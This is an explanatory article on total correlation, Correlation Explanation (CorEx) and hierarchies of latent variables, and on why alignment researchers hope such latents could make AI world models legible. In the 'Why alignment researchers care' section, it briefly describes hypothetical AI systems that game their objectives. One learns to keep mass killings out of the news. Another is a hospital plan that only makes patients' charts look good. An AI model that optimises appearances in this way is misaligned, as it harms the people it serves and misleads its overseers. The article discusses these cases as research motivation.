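# Explaining total correlation with layered latent variables as a route to interpretable world models

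## Total correlation, latent variables and what a legible world model needs

Total correlation measures how strongly a set of variables depend on one another. It is zero when the variables are independent and grows as they become easier to predict from one another. Some machine-learning methods, chiefly Correlation Explanation (CorEx), search for a few hidden variables that account for as much of this dependence as possible, then for further hidden variables behind those, building a layered description of the data. Researchers have applied these methods to gene activity, brain scans, questionnaires and text. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, some researchers hope that similar layered descriptions could let people read the concepts an AI system uses, or inspect a model of the world built separately from any AI agent.

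### Entropy, mutual information and total correlation

Claude Shannon founded information theory in 1948 with a measure of uncertainty called entropy. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x), the entropy in bits is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. Shannon also showed that entropy sets the limit on lossless compression, so no code can record the outcomes of many tosses in fewer bits per toss than the coin's entropy (Ver Steeg, 2017, *Unsupervised Learning via Total Correlation Explanation*).

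Two variables also have a joint entropy, H(X₁, X₂), which is the uncertainty about the pair taken as a whole. Mutual information is the gap between the separate entropies and the joint one:

I(X₁; X₂) = H(X₁) + H(X₂) − H(X₁, X₂)

Two independent fair coins have a joint entropy of 2 bits, so their mutual information is 0. If the coins always match, their joint entropy is only 1 bit and their mutual information is 1 bit, because seeing one coin tells you the other. *Measuring complexity* (2019) points out that mutual information picks up nonlinear relations as well as linear ones. The correlation coefficient can miss nonlinear relations. For example, if a number is drawn with equal probability from −1, 0 and 1, its correlation with its square is zero, even though the number determines its square.

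Total correlation extends the same subtraction to any number of variables:

TC(X) = H(X₁) + … + H(Xₙ) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ)

Three fair coins that always land the same way have 1 bit of entropy each, for a sum of 3 bits, but one bit describes all three, so their total correlation is 2 bits. If the coins were independent, describing them would take all 3 bits, and their total correlation would be 0.

*Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes total correlation as the information a sender saves by encoding a set of variables together instead of separately. Reporting three identical coins separately takes 3 bits, while reporting them together takes 1, a saving of 2 bits. *Multivariate information measures* (2011) writes total correlation as the mutual information between the first two variables, plus the mutual information between that pair and the third variable, and so on.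 For the three coins, each of these two terms is 1 bit. Total correlation is also the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch between probability distributions, between the actual joint distribution and the one the variables would have if they were independent but kept their individual distributions.

| Three fair coins | Sum of separate entropies | Joint entropy | Total correlation |
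|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Two identical, the third independent | 3 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| The third lands heads exactly when the other two differ | 3 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| All identical | 3 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |

Two of these arrangements have the same total correlation, 1 bit, but their dependence is structured differently. In one, two coins match and the third is independent, so one pair carries all the dependence. In the other, the third coin depends on whether the first two differ, so every pair is independent and the dependence appears only when all three coins are considered together. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010) criticizes total correlation more generally for giving no insight into how dependence is spread among the variables. Describing the structure of the dependence as well as its amount requires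 another tool, and latent variables are one candidate.

### Latent variables

A latent variable, or latent, is a variable that we infer from other variables rather than observe directly. Suppose the three identical coins are three screens that display one hidden toss. The toss is a latent. Once you know it, you learn nothing more about one screen by looking at another, so the total correlation given the toss falls from 2 bits to zero. CorEx "explains" dependence in this sense.

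Temperature is a more useful example. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider a gas at equilibrium, divided into chunks that lie far apart. If the molecules in one chunk are moving fast, those in another probably are too, so the chunks are dependent. But once an observer knows the temperature, the details of one chunk don't help in guessing those of another. The temperature summarises the molecules' positions and speeds and is not itself listed among them. John Wentworth's *The Plan* (2025), an annual statement of an alignment research programme, gives a physical reason why this summary works so well. Each collision amplifies any uncertainty about the molecules' motion, until only the total energy, the number of particles and the volume still help any observer make predictions, whether that observer is a human, an alien or a machine.

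Psychologists use latent variables too. *Discovering Structure in High-Dimensional Data Through Correlation Explanation* (Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2014), which introduced CorEx, uses a data set in which about ten thousand people rated fifty statements on a five-point scale. People who agree with "I am the life of the party" tend to agree with certain other statements, and psychologists explain the pattern by extraversion, one of the "Big Five" personality traits. Extraversion has no basis in physics as temperature does, and a sceptic may doubt that people have such a trait at all, rather than a habit of answering similar questions similarly.

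That doubt applies to latents in general. Ver Steeg and Galstyan motivate CorEx by the search for common causes, but each of its latents is a probabilistic function of the data, which maps a set of answers to a probability for each value of the latent. Even if the dependence among the answers disappears given the latent, that does not by itself show whether the latent tracks a real cause or is only a convenient summary.

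### Hierarchies and world models

Latents can depend on one another. Extraversion and agreeableness are correlated, as Ver Steeg and Galstyan note, so even a perfect set of five traits would leave some dependence among the traits. One can then treat the traits as observed variables and look for latents that explain this dependence. Repeating the step produces a hierarchy in which each layer explains dependence among the variables in the layer below. Ver Steeg wants the lower layers to capture local relationships and the higher layers to capture more global ones.

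The alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis gives an everyday example in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1*. Of six people who live in one city, three work at the same company and three belong to the same political movement; one person does both, and one does neither. The state of the company explains what the colleagues have in common, the state of the movement explains what its members have in common, and the state of the city explains what all six have in common. Arranging these latents in layers shows that a model of an employee who is not in the movement needs the company and the layers above it but can leave out the movement, which a flat list of latents would not show.

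A world model represents how some part of the world is structured and behaves, in a form that supports prediction. It may sit inside an AI system, encoded in millions of learned connection strengths, or it may stand alone, as a simulator does. A hierarchy of latents supplies the model's variables, but the model also needs rules for how those variables change and affect one another. Wentworth's *The Plan* lists finding such rules among its open problems. The theory of natural latents, which concerns latents that different observers must share, may identify the variables that belong in a gas law but not the law itself.

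### Where the ideas came from

Satosi Watanabe introduced total correlation in *Information Theoretical Analysis of Multivariate Correlation* (1960). Later writers have also called it multi-information, integration and multivariate constraint. According to *Maximizing Multivariate Information with Error-Correcting Codes* (2018), the study of information shared among many variables began with this measure and a companion, dual total correlation. Watanabe also split total correlation into contributions from successive groupings of the variables, a scheme that Ver Steeg thinks the layers of CorEx generalise.

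The idea that a learner could learn from such dependence came from physiology. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) proposed that the relays between the sense organs and the brain recode incoming messages to cut redundancy while losing little information. Under such a code, common patterns of input take fewer nerve impulses than rare ones. The nervous system can choose the code only if it has registered which patterns are common, so the code also serves as "an internal model of the environment". Barlow added that the recoding could proceed in stages, starting with small neighbouring parts of the input and dealing with more complex redundancy later. A CorEx hierarchy follows much the same plan.

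Barlow's notion of redundancy is broader than total correlation. A biased coin is redundant by itself, because it carries less than the one bit a fair coin would, but a set of independent biased coins has a total correlation of zero. In *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001), Barlow similarly distinguished manifest redundancy, which comes from uneven frequencies of single events and is easy to find, from hidden redundancy, which comes from uneven frequencies of combinations and is hard to find but often more informative. About two million fibres run from the human eyes to the brain, but the first visual area of the cortex alone has perhaps a billion neurons, which would be odd if the purpose were compression. Barlow therefore gave up that part of the original proposal and instead emphasised recognising redundancy and making it explicit. Barlow had already argued in *Unsupervised Learning*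 (1989) that redundancy supplies the knowledge in the brain's maps and models.

Greg Ver Steeg and Aram Galstyan, at the University of Southern California, turned this idea into a practical algorithm in 2014. Some machine learning researchers still build on Barlow's proposal. For example, Lyo, Simoncelli and Savin (2026) start from it in *Unsupervised learning of disentangled world models via diffusion variational autoencoders*.

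### Why alignment researchers care

People mostly care about latent variables. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth observes that people value things like trees, cars and other people's happiness, and hardly ever the light that reaches anyone's eyes. An AI system that learns from human reactions to evidence can therefore learn the wrong thing. Wentworth imagines a system that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People give low rankings to worlds where they notice mass graves, usually in pictures of news broadcasts, so the system infers that they want mass killings kept out of the news. To avoid this mistake, the system would need something in its own model that corresponds to what people mean by a killing, whether or not anyone sees it.

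If an AI used the same latent variables as people, its plans would be much easier to check. An inspector could ask whether a hospital system's plan makes patients well or only makes their charts look good, because the model would represent patients' health and their charts as separate, recognisable variables. Wentworth's programme aims to find such concepts inside trained AI systems. Ruthenis's *Research Agenda* instead proposes building a standalone world model that is powerful, safe, well structured and written in a symbolic language that people can learn to read.

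Both plans rely on the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of Wentworth's work, summarises it as the claim that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions. *What is the natural abstractions hypothesis*, from AISafety.info, argues that if the hypothesis holds, even a very powerful AI would think in concepts that humans can understand, which could make alignment much simpler. *An ontology of representations* (2026) disagrees, arguing that capable systems need not converge on one shared model of reality. The gas example supports convergence, but a gas is unusually simple.

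### Stability, legibility and coverage

Whether a particular set of latents could serve these plans depends on three things that one can test.

A latent's stability is its tendency to recur when one repeats the fit from another random start, on a fresh sample, with a larger or smaller model, or with a different learner. Relabelling doesn't count as a change, so an algorithm can code extraverts as 1 or as 0. Mutual information is a convenient check because it ignores labels. Two binary latents that divide people into the same two equal halves share exactly 1 bit, however each one numbers the halves, and two unrelated latents share none. A latent that fails to recur on the same data from another random start depends partly on where the search began. Agreement between different learners is a harder standard, and it matters most for alignment because a person and an AI system are different learners.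 Two models can make exactly the same predictions with entirely different internal structures, a difficulty that Wentworth and Lorell trace to the philosopher W. V. Quine.

A latent is legible if a person can state its meaning correctly and use that statement to predict when the latent will take which value. A plausible label is not enough. Suppose a latent in a collection of documents is associated with the words "season", "coach" and "score", and a reader calls it "sport". The label passes if the reader can then predict the latent's value for documents that were not used to name it, including ones about theatre seasons and film scores. Numerical scores cannot replace this test, because quantitative measures of representation quality often agree poorly with human judgment, as Ver Steeg and Galstyan acknowledge. Fluent descriptions cannot replace it either. *Natural Language Autoencoders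 Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method from the AI company Anthropic that generates prose explanations of a language model's internal activity, but a reader still has to check whether such an explanation predicts anything.

Latents that explain total correlation may still be hard to interpret. Barlow predicted in 1961 that the outputs of a redundancy-reducing code might correspond to rather complex features of the input, with no simple physical description. Ruthenis raises a different worry, using the example of a toy shop's catalogue. Once the hierarchy has a latent for "product", the latent below it may hold only the correction that turns a product into a toy, rather than the full concept of "toy". That correction makes little sense without the latent above it, so a reader may have to judge legibility along a whole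 branch of the hierarchy.

Coverage is the extent to which the latents capture what matters for prediction and for safety. Energy, particle number and volume cover a gas in equilibrium almost perfectly for predicting its motion. Safety can require more than good average prediction, because dangerous events may be rare, and rare events contribute few bits. Two detectors that always agree about an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance have a total correlation of about 0.011 bits, whether the event is a flickering lamp or a reactor failure. Two fair coins that always land the same way have a total correlation of 1 bit. Barlow warned that ignoring hidden redundancy can lead to "catastrophic errors" in judging what is probably true of the environment. Testing coverage therefore requires a list of things the model must not leave out, written by someone who hasn't first looked at the latents.

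## What it means for a latent to explain dependence

CorEx chooses its latents by a single score, explained total correlation. The score begins with conditional total correlation, which is the dependence left among the observed variables X₁, …, Xₙ once you know the latent Y:

TC(X|Y) = Σ H(Xᵢ|Y) − H(X|Y)

Here H(Xᵢ|Y) is the average uncertainty about Xᵢ that remains for someone who knows Y. Explained total correlation is the drop from the original dependence to what is left:

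TC(X;Y) = TC(X) − TC(X|Y)

Writing out both terms and pairing each entropy with its conditional version gives a more useful form:

TC(X;Y) = Σ [H(Xᵢ) − H(Xᵢ|Y)] − [H(X) − H(X|Y)] = Σ I(Xᵢ;Y) − I(X;Y)

The first term adds up the information Y gives about each variable taken alone, and the second subtracts the information Y gives about all the variables taken together. Suppose Y records one bit. If only one variable carries that bit, both terms are 1 and the score is zero. If three identical coins carry it, the first term is 3 and the second is 1, so the score is 2 bits, which is the coins' full total correlation. If the bit is whether two independent coins match, neither coin carries it alone, so the first term is 0, the second is still 1, and the score is −1. The score therefore favours information that many variables repeat. Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2015), in *Maximally Informative Hierarchical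 Representations of High-Dimensional Data*, compare maximising it to lossy compression that preserves the most redundant information.

### Three noisy coins

Take a hidden fair coin and three visible coins. Each visible coin copies the hidden one but comes out wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. All three visible coins agree with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 0.73, so three heads and three tails each have probability 0.365, and each of the six mixed patterns has probability 0.045. The joint entropy is

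H(X) = −2 × 0.365 log₂ 0.365 − 6 × 0.045 log₂ 0.045 ≈ 2.27 bits

Each visible coin is fair, so the separate entropies add up to 3 bits and the total correlation is about 0.73 bits.

Now let the latent be the majority vote. The vote matches each visible coin 91% of the time, so it provides 0.56 bits of information about each coin, or 1.69 bits summed over the three. The data fully determine the vote, which is equally likely to be heads or tails, so I(X;Y) is 1 bit. The vote therefore explains 1.69 − 1 = 0.69 bits and leaves 0.04 bits unexplained. This remaining dependence comes from the voting rule. If the majority is heads, at most one coin can show tails, so a tail on one coin guarantees heads on the other two.

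A latent that includes some randomness can explain more of the dependence than the majority vote does. When the visible coins are unanimous, the hidden coin matches them with probability 0.9986. When they split two to one, it matches the majority with probability 0.9. A latent drawn with these probabilities has the same statistical relation to the visible coins as the hidden coin has, and it explains all 0.73 bits. It carries less information than the majority vote about each visible coin, but the amount subtracted, its information about all three coins together, is also smaller. Always choosing the latent's more likely value, instead of drawing it at random, gives the majority vote again.

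| Latent | Number of values | Σ I(Xᵢ;Y) | I(X;Y) | Explained | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the number of heads is odd | 2 | 0.96 | 1.00 | −0.04 | 0.77 |
| Copy of the first coin | 2 | 1.64 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Majority vote | 2 | 1.69 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Random draw that mimics the hidden coin | 2 | 1.59 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Copy of the first two coins | 4 | 2.41 | 1.68 | 0.73 | 0 |
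| Copy of all three coins | 8 | 3.00 | 2.27 | 0.73 | 0 |

Apart from the same latent with its labels swapped, no other two-valued latent explains all the dependence here. This follows from a condition by Joseph Kruskal that Karakasis and Saad (2026) apply to latents of this kind in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*. For a two-valued latent, each coin counts as 2 if the latent changes its odds and as 1 if not. The latent is unique if the counts add up to at least twice its number of values, plus the number of variables, minus one. Three coins reach the required 6 exactly. Two coins would reach 4 but need 5, and the latent is not unique in that case, because a copy of the first coin would also explain the dependence between them.

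### The copying solution

The table shows three latents that explain all of the dependence, and two of them just copy data. A latent Y that records every variable always explains all of the dependence, because Σ I(Xᵢ;Y) is then the sum of the separate entropies, I(X;Y) is the joint entropy, and their difference is TC(X). Once you know Y, no variable is uncertain, so no dependence can remain. Recording all the variables but one is also enough, because dependence requires at least two uncertain variables.

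Philosophers of science found the same result in another form. *When are probabilistic explanations possible* (Suppes and Zanotti, 1981) showed that some hidden variable makes two-valued variables conditionally independent exactly when they have a joint probability distribution. *Probabilistic causality in space and time* (Suppes, 1988) adds that one can always construct the hidden variable so that it fixes every observed value. So some latent explains all the dependence in any data set, even one with no interesting structure.

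Saying that a latent explains dependence is informative only if the latent's size is limited. The original version of CorEx fixes the number of values k that each latent may take, and Ver Steeg and Galstyan set k to 2 throughout their 2014 experiments. They correctly note that the score reaches its maximum at some finite k, where the data fit a "naive Bayes" model, in which one parent variable accounts for all the dependence. But a latent that copies all but one of the variables fits such a model too. With fifty questionnaire items and five possible answers to each, that latent could need 5⁴⁹ values. In a sample of ten thousand people, however, ten thousand values are enough, one for each respondent.

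The objective cannot be used to choose k, because raising the limit on k never lowers the best attainable score. It does keep the number of latents down. The 2014 version assigns each variable to one latent and adds up the dependence explained within each group. If every variable had its own latent, no group would contain any dependence and the total would be zero. Without a limit on k, though, a single group whose latent copies the data would always be among the best arrangements.

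### Several latents and several layers

Data usually need more than one two-valued latent. Let Y now stand for latents Y₁, …, Yₘ, each drawn separately from the data. Ver Steeg and Galstyan prove that the explained total correlation then splits in two:

TC(X;Y) = TC(Y) + TC_L(X;Y), where TC_L(X;Y) = Σᵢ I(Xᵢ;Y) − Σⱼ I(Yⱼ;X)

Because the latents are drawn separately given the data, the information they jointly carry about it, I(X;Y), equals the sum of what each carries minus their overlap, TC(Y). Substituting this for I(X;Y) in the earlier formula proves the result.

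The new quantity, TC_L, subtracts the full information that each latent carries about the variables, even when latents overlap. If two latents both equal the majority vote of the noisy coins, they still explain 0.69 bits together, but TC_L subtracts the vote's information twice and comes to −0.31. The 1-bit difference is the dependence between the two identical latents. Maximising TC_L therefore discourages duplicate latents, and it also discourages copying the coins into separate latents. Three latents that each copy one coin have a TC_L of zero, because they depend on one another exactly as much as the coins do. A single eight-valued latent that copies all three coins avoids this penalty because there is no other latent for it to overlap with.

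Dependence among the latents is what the next layer has to explain. Suppose three visible coins copy a hidden coin A perfectly, three others copy a hidden coin B perfectly, and A and B agree 90% of the time. The joint entropy is 1.47 bits, so the total correlation is 6 − 1.47 = 4.53 bits. A first layer with the latents A and B contributes 6 − 2 = 4 bits. The remaining 0.53 bits are the dependence between A and B, and a second-layer latent that copies A explains all of it. Applying the same step at every layer, with Y⁰ standing for the data, gives a lower bound:

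TC(X) ≥ Σₖ TC_L(Yᵏ⁻¹;Yᵏ)

The bound matters because total correlation is nearly impossible to measure directly in data with many variables. For 300 two-valued variables, it depends on the probabilities of 2³⁰⁰ patterns. For the latents that CorEx learns, computing the bound requires only the relation between each latent and each variable, which can be estimated from a modest sample. The bound also quantifies each layer's contribution, so a user can stop adding layers when the contributions become negligible. In one test, Ver Steeg and Galstyan generated 400 variables from four independent hidden coin flips with slight noise. Using 100 samples, they obtained a bound within 1% of the true total correlation. This was an easy case because each variable almost determined the value of its hidden coin.

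There is an upper bound as well, for discrete variables and a hierarchy with a single latent at the top:

TC(X) ≤ Σₖ [TC_L(Yᵏ⁻¹;Yᵏ) + Σᵢ H(Yᵢᵏ⁻¹|Yᵏ)]

The extra term measures how unpredictable each variable is from the layer above. If every variable is perfectly predictable, the two bounds meet and the hierarchy provably accounts for all the dependence. Noise makes the upper bound much less useful. For the majority vote, the upper bound is 0.69 + 3 × 0.44 ≈ 2 bits, far above the true 0.73, because the gap includes each coin's own errors as well as the 0.04 bits of dependence that the vote misses. The two-layer example explains all the dependence but still has a gap of 0.47 bits, because B is not fully predictable from A. A wide gap is therefore weak evidence that a hierarchy has missed something, especially with data as noisy as questionnaire answers.

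### When the arrows can be reversed

CorEx computes its latents from the data, so in a diagram of the method the arrows run from the data to the latents. A generative model has arrows in the opposite direction. It first draws the latents independently and then draws each observed variable given the latents. Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2018), in *Low Complexity Gaussian Latent Factor Models and a Blessing of Dimensionality*, prove that the second picture also describes the joint distribution exactly when

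TC(X|Y) + TC(Y) = 0

Neither term can be negative, so both must be zero. Because the first is zero, the observed variables are independent given the latents, and p(x|y) is the product of the p(xᵢ|y). Because the second is zero, the latents are independent, and p(y) is the product of the p(yⱼ). Multiplying p(x|y) by p(y) gives the generative model. Conversely, if the joint distribution factorizes this way, both terms are zero.

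Rearranging the earlier decomposition gives TC(X|Y) + TC(Y) = TC(X) − TC_L(X;Y), so minimizing the sum on the left is the same as maximizing the lower bound TC_L, and the sum is zero exactly when a one-layer bound is tight. In a hierarchy, the latents in one layer may depend on one another as long as the layer above explains that dependence. Ver Steeg therefore replaces the sum with the dependence left in each layer given the next, added up over all layers.

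The majority vote narrowly fails the condition, with a sum of 0.04. If we reversed its arrows anyway, we would toss a fair coin and copy it three times with a 9% error rate. The copies would all agree 75.4% of the time, compared with 73% for the real coins. The random draw that mimics the hidden coin meets the condition, and reversing its arrows reproduces the data exactly.

"Generate" here describes probabilities, not causes. The eight-valued copy meets the condition too, since one could roll a loaded eight-sided die and read the three coins off its face. The data also fit a model with no hidden coin, in which the first visible coin influences the second and both influence the third.

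Strong dependence can still support a weaker causal conclusion. *Information-theoretic inference of common ancestors* (Steudel and Ay, 2010) proves that if the dependence among variables exceeds a certain bound, some of them must share a common ancestor in any causal diagram that fits. *Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2012) gives an example with three languages. If the separate entropies of their vocabularies add up to more than twice the joint entropy, a common precursor must have influenced all three. The noisy coins don't meet this condition, because their separate entropies add up to 3 bits and twice their joint entropy is 2 × 2.27 = 4.54 bits.

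The three coins pass a finer test for a common ancestor. By Steudel and Ay's theorem, if three variables X = (X₁, X₂, X₃) have no common ancestor, then I(X;Y) is at least half of Σ I(Xᵢ;Y) for any noisy function Y of them. Suppose Y is heads with probability 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2 when three, two, one or none of the coins show heads. Then I(X;Y) is 0.21 bits, less than the 0.23 bits that is half the sum, so the coins must have a common ancestor. But a variable counts as its own ancestor in this theorem, so the common ancestor could be the first visible coin rather than a hidden variable.

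### Other information principles on the same coins

InfoMax, which Ralph Linsker proposed in 1988, maximises the mutual information I(X;Y) between the data and their representation. With no limit on the representation's size, the InfoMax solution would be to copy all three coins, for 2.27 bits. CorEx's objective allows that solution without favouring it, while InfoMax's strictly favours it. With a two-valued latent, InfoMax gives the same score to the majority vote, a copy of the first coin, and a report of whether the number of heads is odd, because each carries exactly 1 bit about the data. Yet the last of these explains a negative amount of dependence. Ver Steeg notes that clustering by InfoMax can even get worse as the amount of data grows.

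The information bottleneck instead compresses the data as far as possible while preserving information about a chosen label Z. It minimises I(X;Y) − βI(Y;Z), where β sets how much the label matters. It cannot be applied to unlabelled coins because it needs a Z. If the labels were the hidden coin's true values, the majority vote would be the best fixed two-valued summary for large β. If the label were the first visible coin, the bottleneck would keep that coin and discard the others. CorEx can be seen as a bottleneck in which every observed variable serves as a label, so it needs no outside labels and no single variable determines the result.

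Independent component analysis (ICA) recodes the data so that the outputs are as independent as possible, which means minimising TC(Y). TC(Y) is always zero for a single latent, so ICA needs several outputs and a requirement that they preserve the data. ICA usually handles continuous signals, but a similar recoding of the coins could keep the first coin and report whether each of the others differs from it. This loses no information and cuts the total correlation from 0.73 to 0.09 bits. However, no single output summarises all three coins, and the one that best predicts the hidden coin is just the first coin, which is wrong 10% of the time. A one-layer CorEx also penalises dependence among latents, but it requires them to explain the dependence in the data as well, and further layers can explain any dependence that remains among them.

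The closest related idea is the common information that Aaron Wyner defined in 1975. Wyner requires the latent to explain all the dependence, and among the latents that do, he chooses the one that carries the least information about the data. This rules out copying without limiting how many values the latent can take. *The Common Information of N Dependent Random Variables* (Liu, Xu and Chen, 2010) extended the definition beyond two variables and solved a family of examples that includes these three noisy coins. The best latent is the hidden coin, which carries about 0.86 bits of information about the visible coins, compared with 1.68 for a copy of two of them and 2.27 for a copy of all three. With only two visible coins, the hidden coin carries 0.74 bits. As more are added, the figure approaches 1 bit, the hidden coin's full entropy, because enough noisy copies reveal the hidden coin almost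 perfectly.

Wyner's rule is a more principled safeguard than a fixed k, but it is much harder to apply. *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case* (2019) notes that explicit formulas exist for only a few special cases. Ver Steeg, Gao and colleagues (2016), in *Sifting Common Information from Many Variables*, therefore instead fix the size of the representation and minimise the remaining dependence, as CorEx does. For the three noisy coins with a two-valued latent, both methods select the hidden coin. For two noisy coins they can differ, because Wyner's rule still selects the hidden coin, while a copy of either visible coin gets the same CorEx score as the hidden coin.

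Even Wyner's latent can combine several separate things. Liu and colleagues describe three variables built from three independent hidden items, with each pair of variables sharing one item. If the items are fair coins, the smallest single latent that explains all the dependence must contain all three coins, although no coin appears in all three variables. They remark that "common" is a poor name for such a quantity. Three two-valued latents, one for each coin, explain the same 3 bits of dependence and are easier to read, if the method lets a variable depend on more than one latent. The 2014 version of CorEx does not allow this, so with two-valued latents it could explain only 1 of the 3 bits in this example.

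## How the latents are fitted and stacked into layers

Defining a two-valued latent requires a probability for every pattern the data could show. Fifty yes-or-no questions have more than 10¹⁵ patterns, too many to search directly. The 2014 algorithm of Ver Steeg and Galstyan avoids that search because the best latents have a simple form. It starts with random latents, measures how each one relates to each variable, recomputes the latents from those measurements, and repeats the last two steps.

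The user supplies a table with one row per sample and one column per variable, and chooses the number of latents m and the number of values k that each can take. The steps are then:

1. For each row and each latent, draw random label probabilities p(yⱼ|x). For each variable i and latent j, draw a weight αᵢⱼ between 0.5 and 1, which sets how strongly the variable influences the latent.
2. Average the label probabilities over all rows to get p(yⱼ), and over the rows where variable i has a particular value to get p(yⱼ|xᵢ). These averages are the marginals.
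3. Compute the mutual information I(Xᵢ;Yⱼ) from the marginals.
4. Move each weight 30% of the way towards a target. The target is 1 for the latent that has the most information about the variable, and lower for the others.
5. Recompute the label probabilities of every row from the marginals and the weights.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the score stops changing.
7. Give each row its most likely label for each latent, and use the table of labels as the data for the next layer.

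### The update formula

Step 5 uses this formula:

p(yⱼ|x) = [p(yⱼ) / Zⱼ(x)] × Πᵢ [p(yⱼ|xᵢ) / p(yⱼ)]^αᵢⱼ

Each variable multiplies the starting probability p(yⱼ) by a ratio, which is above 1 if the variable's value makes the label more likely and below 1 if less likely. The ratio counts in full when the variable's weight is 1 and has no effect when the weight is 0. Zⱼ(x) scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. With all the weights at 1, this is Bayes' rule for variables that are independent given the latent, the condition CorEx optimizes for. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum, so a latent works much like a unit in a neural network, which applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum.

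Ver Steeg and Galstyan derive the formula by setting the derivative of the objective to zero while holding the weights fixed. The objective's reward terms measure information about single variables, so they depend only on the marginals. The penalty term, I(X;Y), involves whole patterns, but its derivative for one pattern contains only that pattern's own label probability. Solving for this probability leaves only one-variable marginals on the right-hand side. For two-valued variables and a two-valued latent, these marginals require 2n + 1 numbers instead of 2ⁿ.

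The marginals and the labels depend on each other, so the formula is only a condition that a solution must satisfy, and the algorithm has to iterate. It computes labels just for the rows in the table, not the vast number of patterns that never occurred.

The weights divide the variables among the latents. The target in step 4 is

exp(γ [I(Xᵢ;Yⱼ) − the largest I(Xᵢ;Y) of any latent])

with the mutual information divided by the variable's entropy. At first γ is 1, so even a latent that trails badly has a target of at least 0.37 and can still learn from the variable. As a latent explains more dependence, its γ grows into the hundreds and its weights on variables that other latents predict better fall towards zero. Assigning each variable outright to its best latent from the start would be simpler, but Ver Steeg and Galstyan found that it makes the search rough, since the first assignments would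 rest on random labels.

### One round on a small table

Ver Steeg and Pereyra, who wrote the original program, document it with an example dataset of four rows and five variables. The first three variables always match one another, and so do the last two. Suppose we fit two latents and all the weights start at 0.75. The table shows the probability of label 1 before and after one round, for one possible random start.

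| Row | Data | Latent 1, before | Latent 1, after | Latent 2, before | Latent 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| B | 0 0 0 1 1 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| C | 1 1 1 0 0 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| D | 1 1 1 1 1 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

Latent 1 averages 0.5 overall, 0.425 in rows A and B, where the first three variables are 0, and 0.475 in rows A and C, where the last two are 0. It therefore shares slightly more information with each of the first three variables (0.016 bits) than with each of the last two (0.002 bits). Latent 2 happens to start out sharing more with each of the last two.

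In this round, each latent's weights rise only slightly, to 0.825 on the variables it predicts better and 0.821 on the others.

For row A and label 1 of latent 1, each of the first three variables contributes a factor of (0.425/0.5)^0.825 ≈ 0.87, and each of the last two contributes (0.475/0.5)^0.821 ≈ 0.96. Multiplying all five by the starting probability of 0.5 gives 0.307. The same calculation for label 0 gives 0.766. Dividing 0.307 by the sum of the two gives 0.29, the new probability in the table.

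The new labels are further from 0.5 than the old ones in almost every row, because several variables favor the same label and their ratios multiply. This is how the algorithm turns a random imbalance in the labels into a latent. By the third round the weights have separated, to about 0.91 on the variables each latent predicts better and 0.5 on the rest. The fit ends at the solution Ver Steeg and Pereyra report, where latent 1 splits the rows into A and B versus C and D, and latent 2 splits them into A and C versus B and D. The first explains 2 bits and the second 1 bit, which add up to the table's total correlation. The two latents are independent, so a second layer would have nothing to explain.

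The program gets these scores with almost no extra computation. Once the labels have settled, the average of log₂ Zⱼ(x) over the rows is the dependence that latent j explains. The score log₂ Zⱼ(x) can also be computed for a new row. The documentation of *Bio CorEx*, a later version of the program, gives the example of the row 1 1 1 0 1, in which the last two variables disagree for the first time. Latent 1 still scores 2 bits, but latent 2, which had learned that those variables match, scores about −9 bits. Averaging the scores over many new rows is a useful way to check whether a latent has captured a real pattern or an accident of the sample.

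### What the updates guarantee

Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2015) prove that if the weights are held fixed at values between 0 and 1, no update lowers the objective and the procedure converges to a stationary point, where further updates change nothing. They treat the label probabilities and the two kinds of marginals as separate quantities. Each part of an update maximizes the objective over one of these quantities while holding the others fixed, so the objective cannot fall. It also cannot exceed the total correlation of the data, so it must level off.

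A stationary point may still be a poor solution. If every row has the same label probabilities, each ratio in the formula is 1 and the labels never change, although the latent explains nothing. The random start avoids this. The updates can also get stuck when we fit a single latent to the small table. If the initial labels group row A with C and B with D, the updates don't change them and the score stays at 1 bit, although grouping A with B and C with D would score 2 bits.

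The theorem also doesn't cover step 4. Ver Steeg and Galstyan acknowledge that changing the weights may lower the objective, so their 2015 version stops the run when the changes have brought no improvement over the last ten rounds. In the 2014 version, the bound on total correlation requires each variable's weights to add up to 1 across the latents, but the random starting weights break this rule. If two latents ended up identical, the formula for the target would give both full weight on the same variables, and the program would count the same dependence twice.

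The usual remedy for poor solutions is to run the program from several random starts and keep the result that explains the most total correlation, as *Anchored Correlation Explanation* (2016) recommends for text. The latents in that result may not appear again in another set of runs.

### Running cost

Each round takes on the order of m × n × N operations for n variables, m latents and N rows. Doubling the number of variables doubles the work, and doubling the number of latents as well quadruples it. In 2015 an unoptimised program took about 12 minutes to fit three latents to 20,000 variables on a three-year-old laptop. A run on gene data with 200 latents in the first layer and extra smoothing of the estimates took more than a day, according to the *Bio CorEx* documentation.

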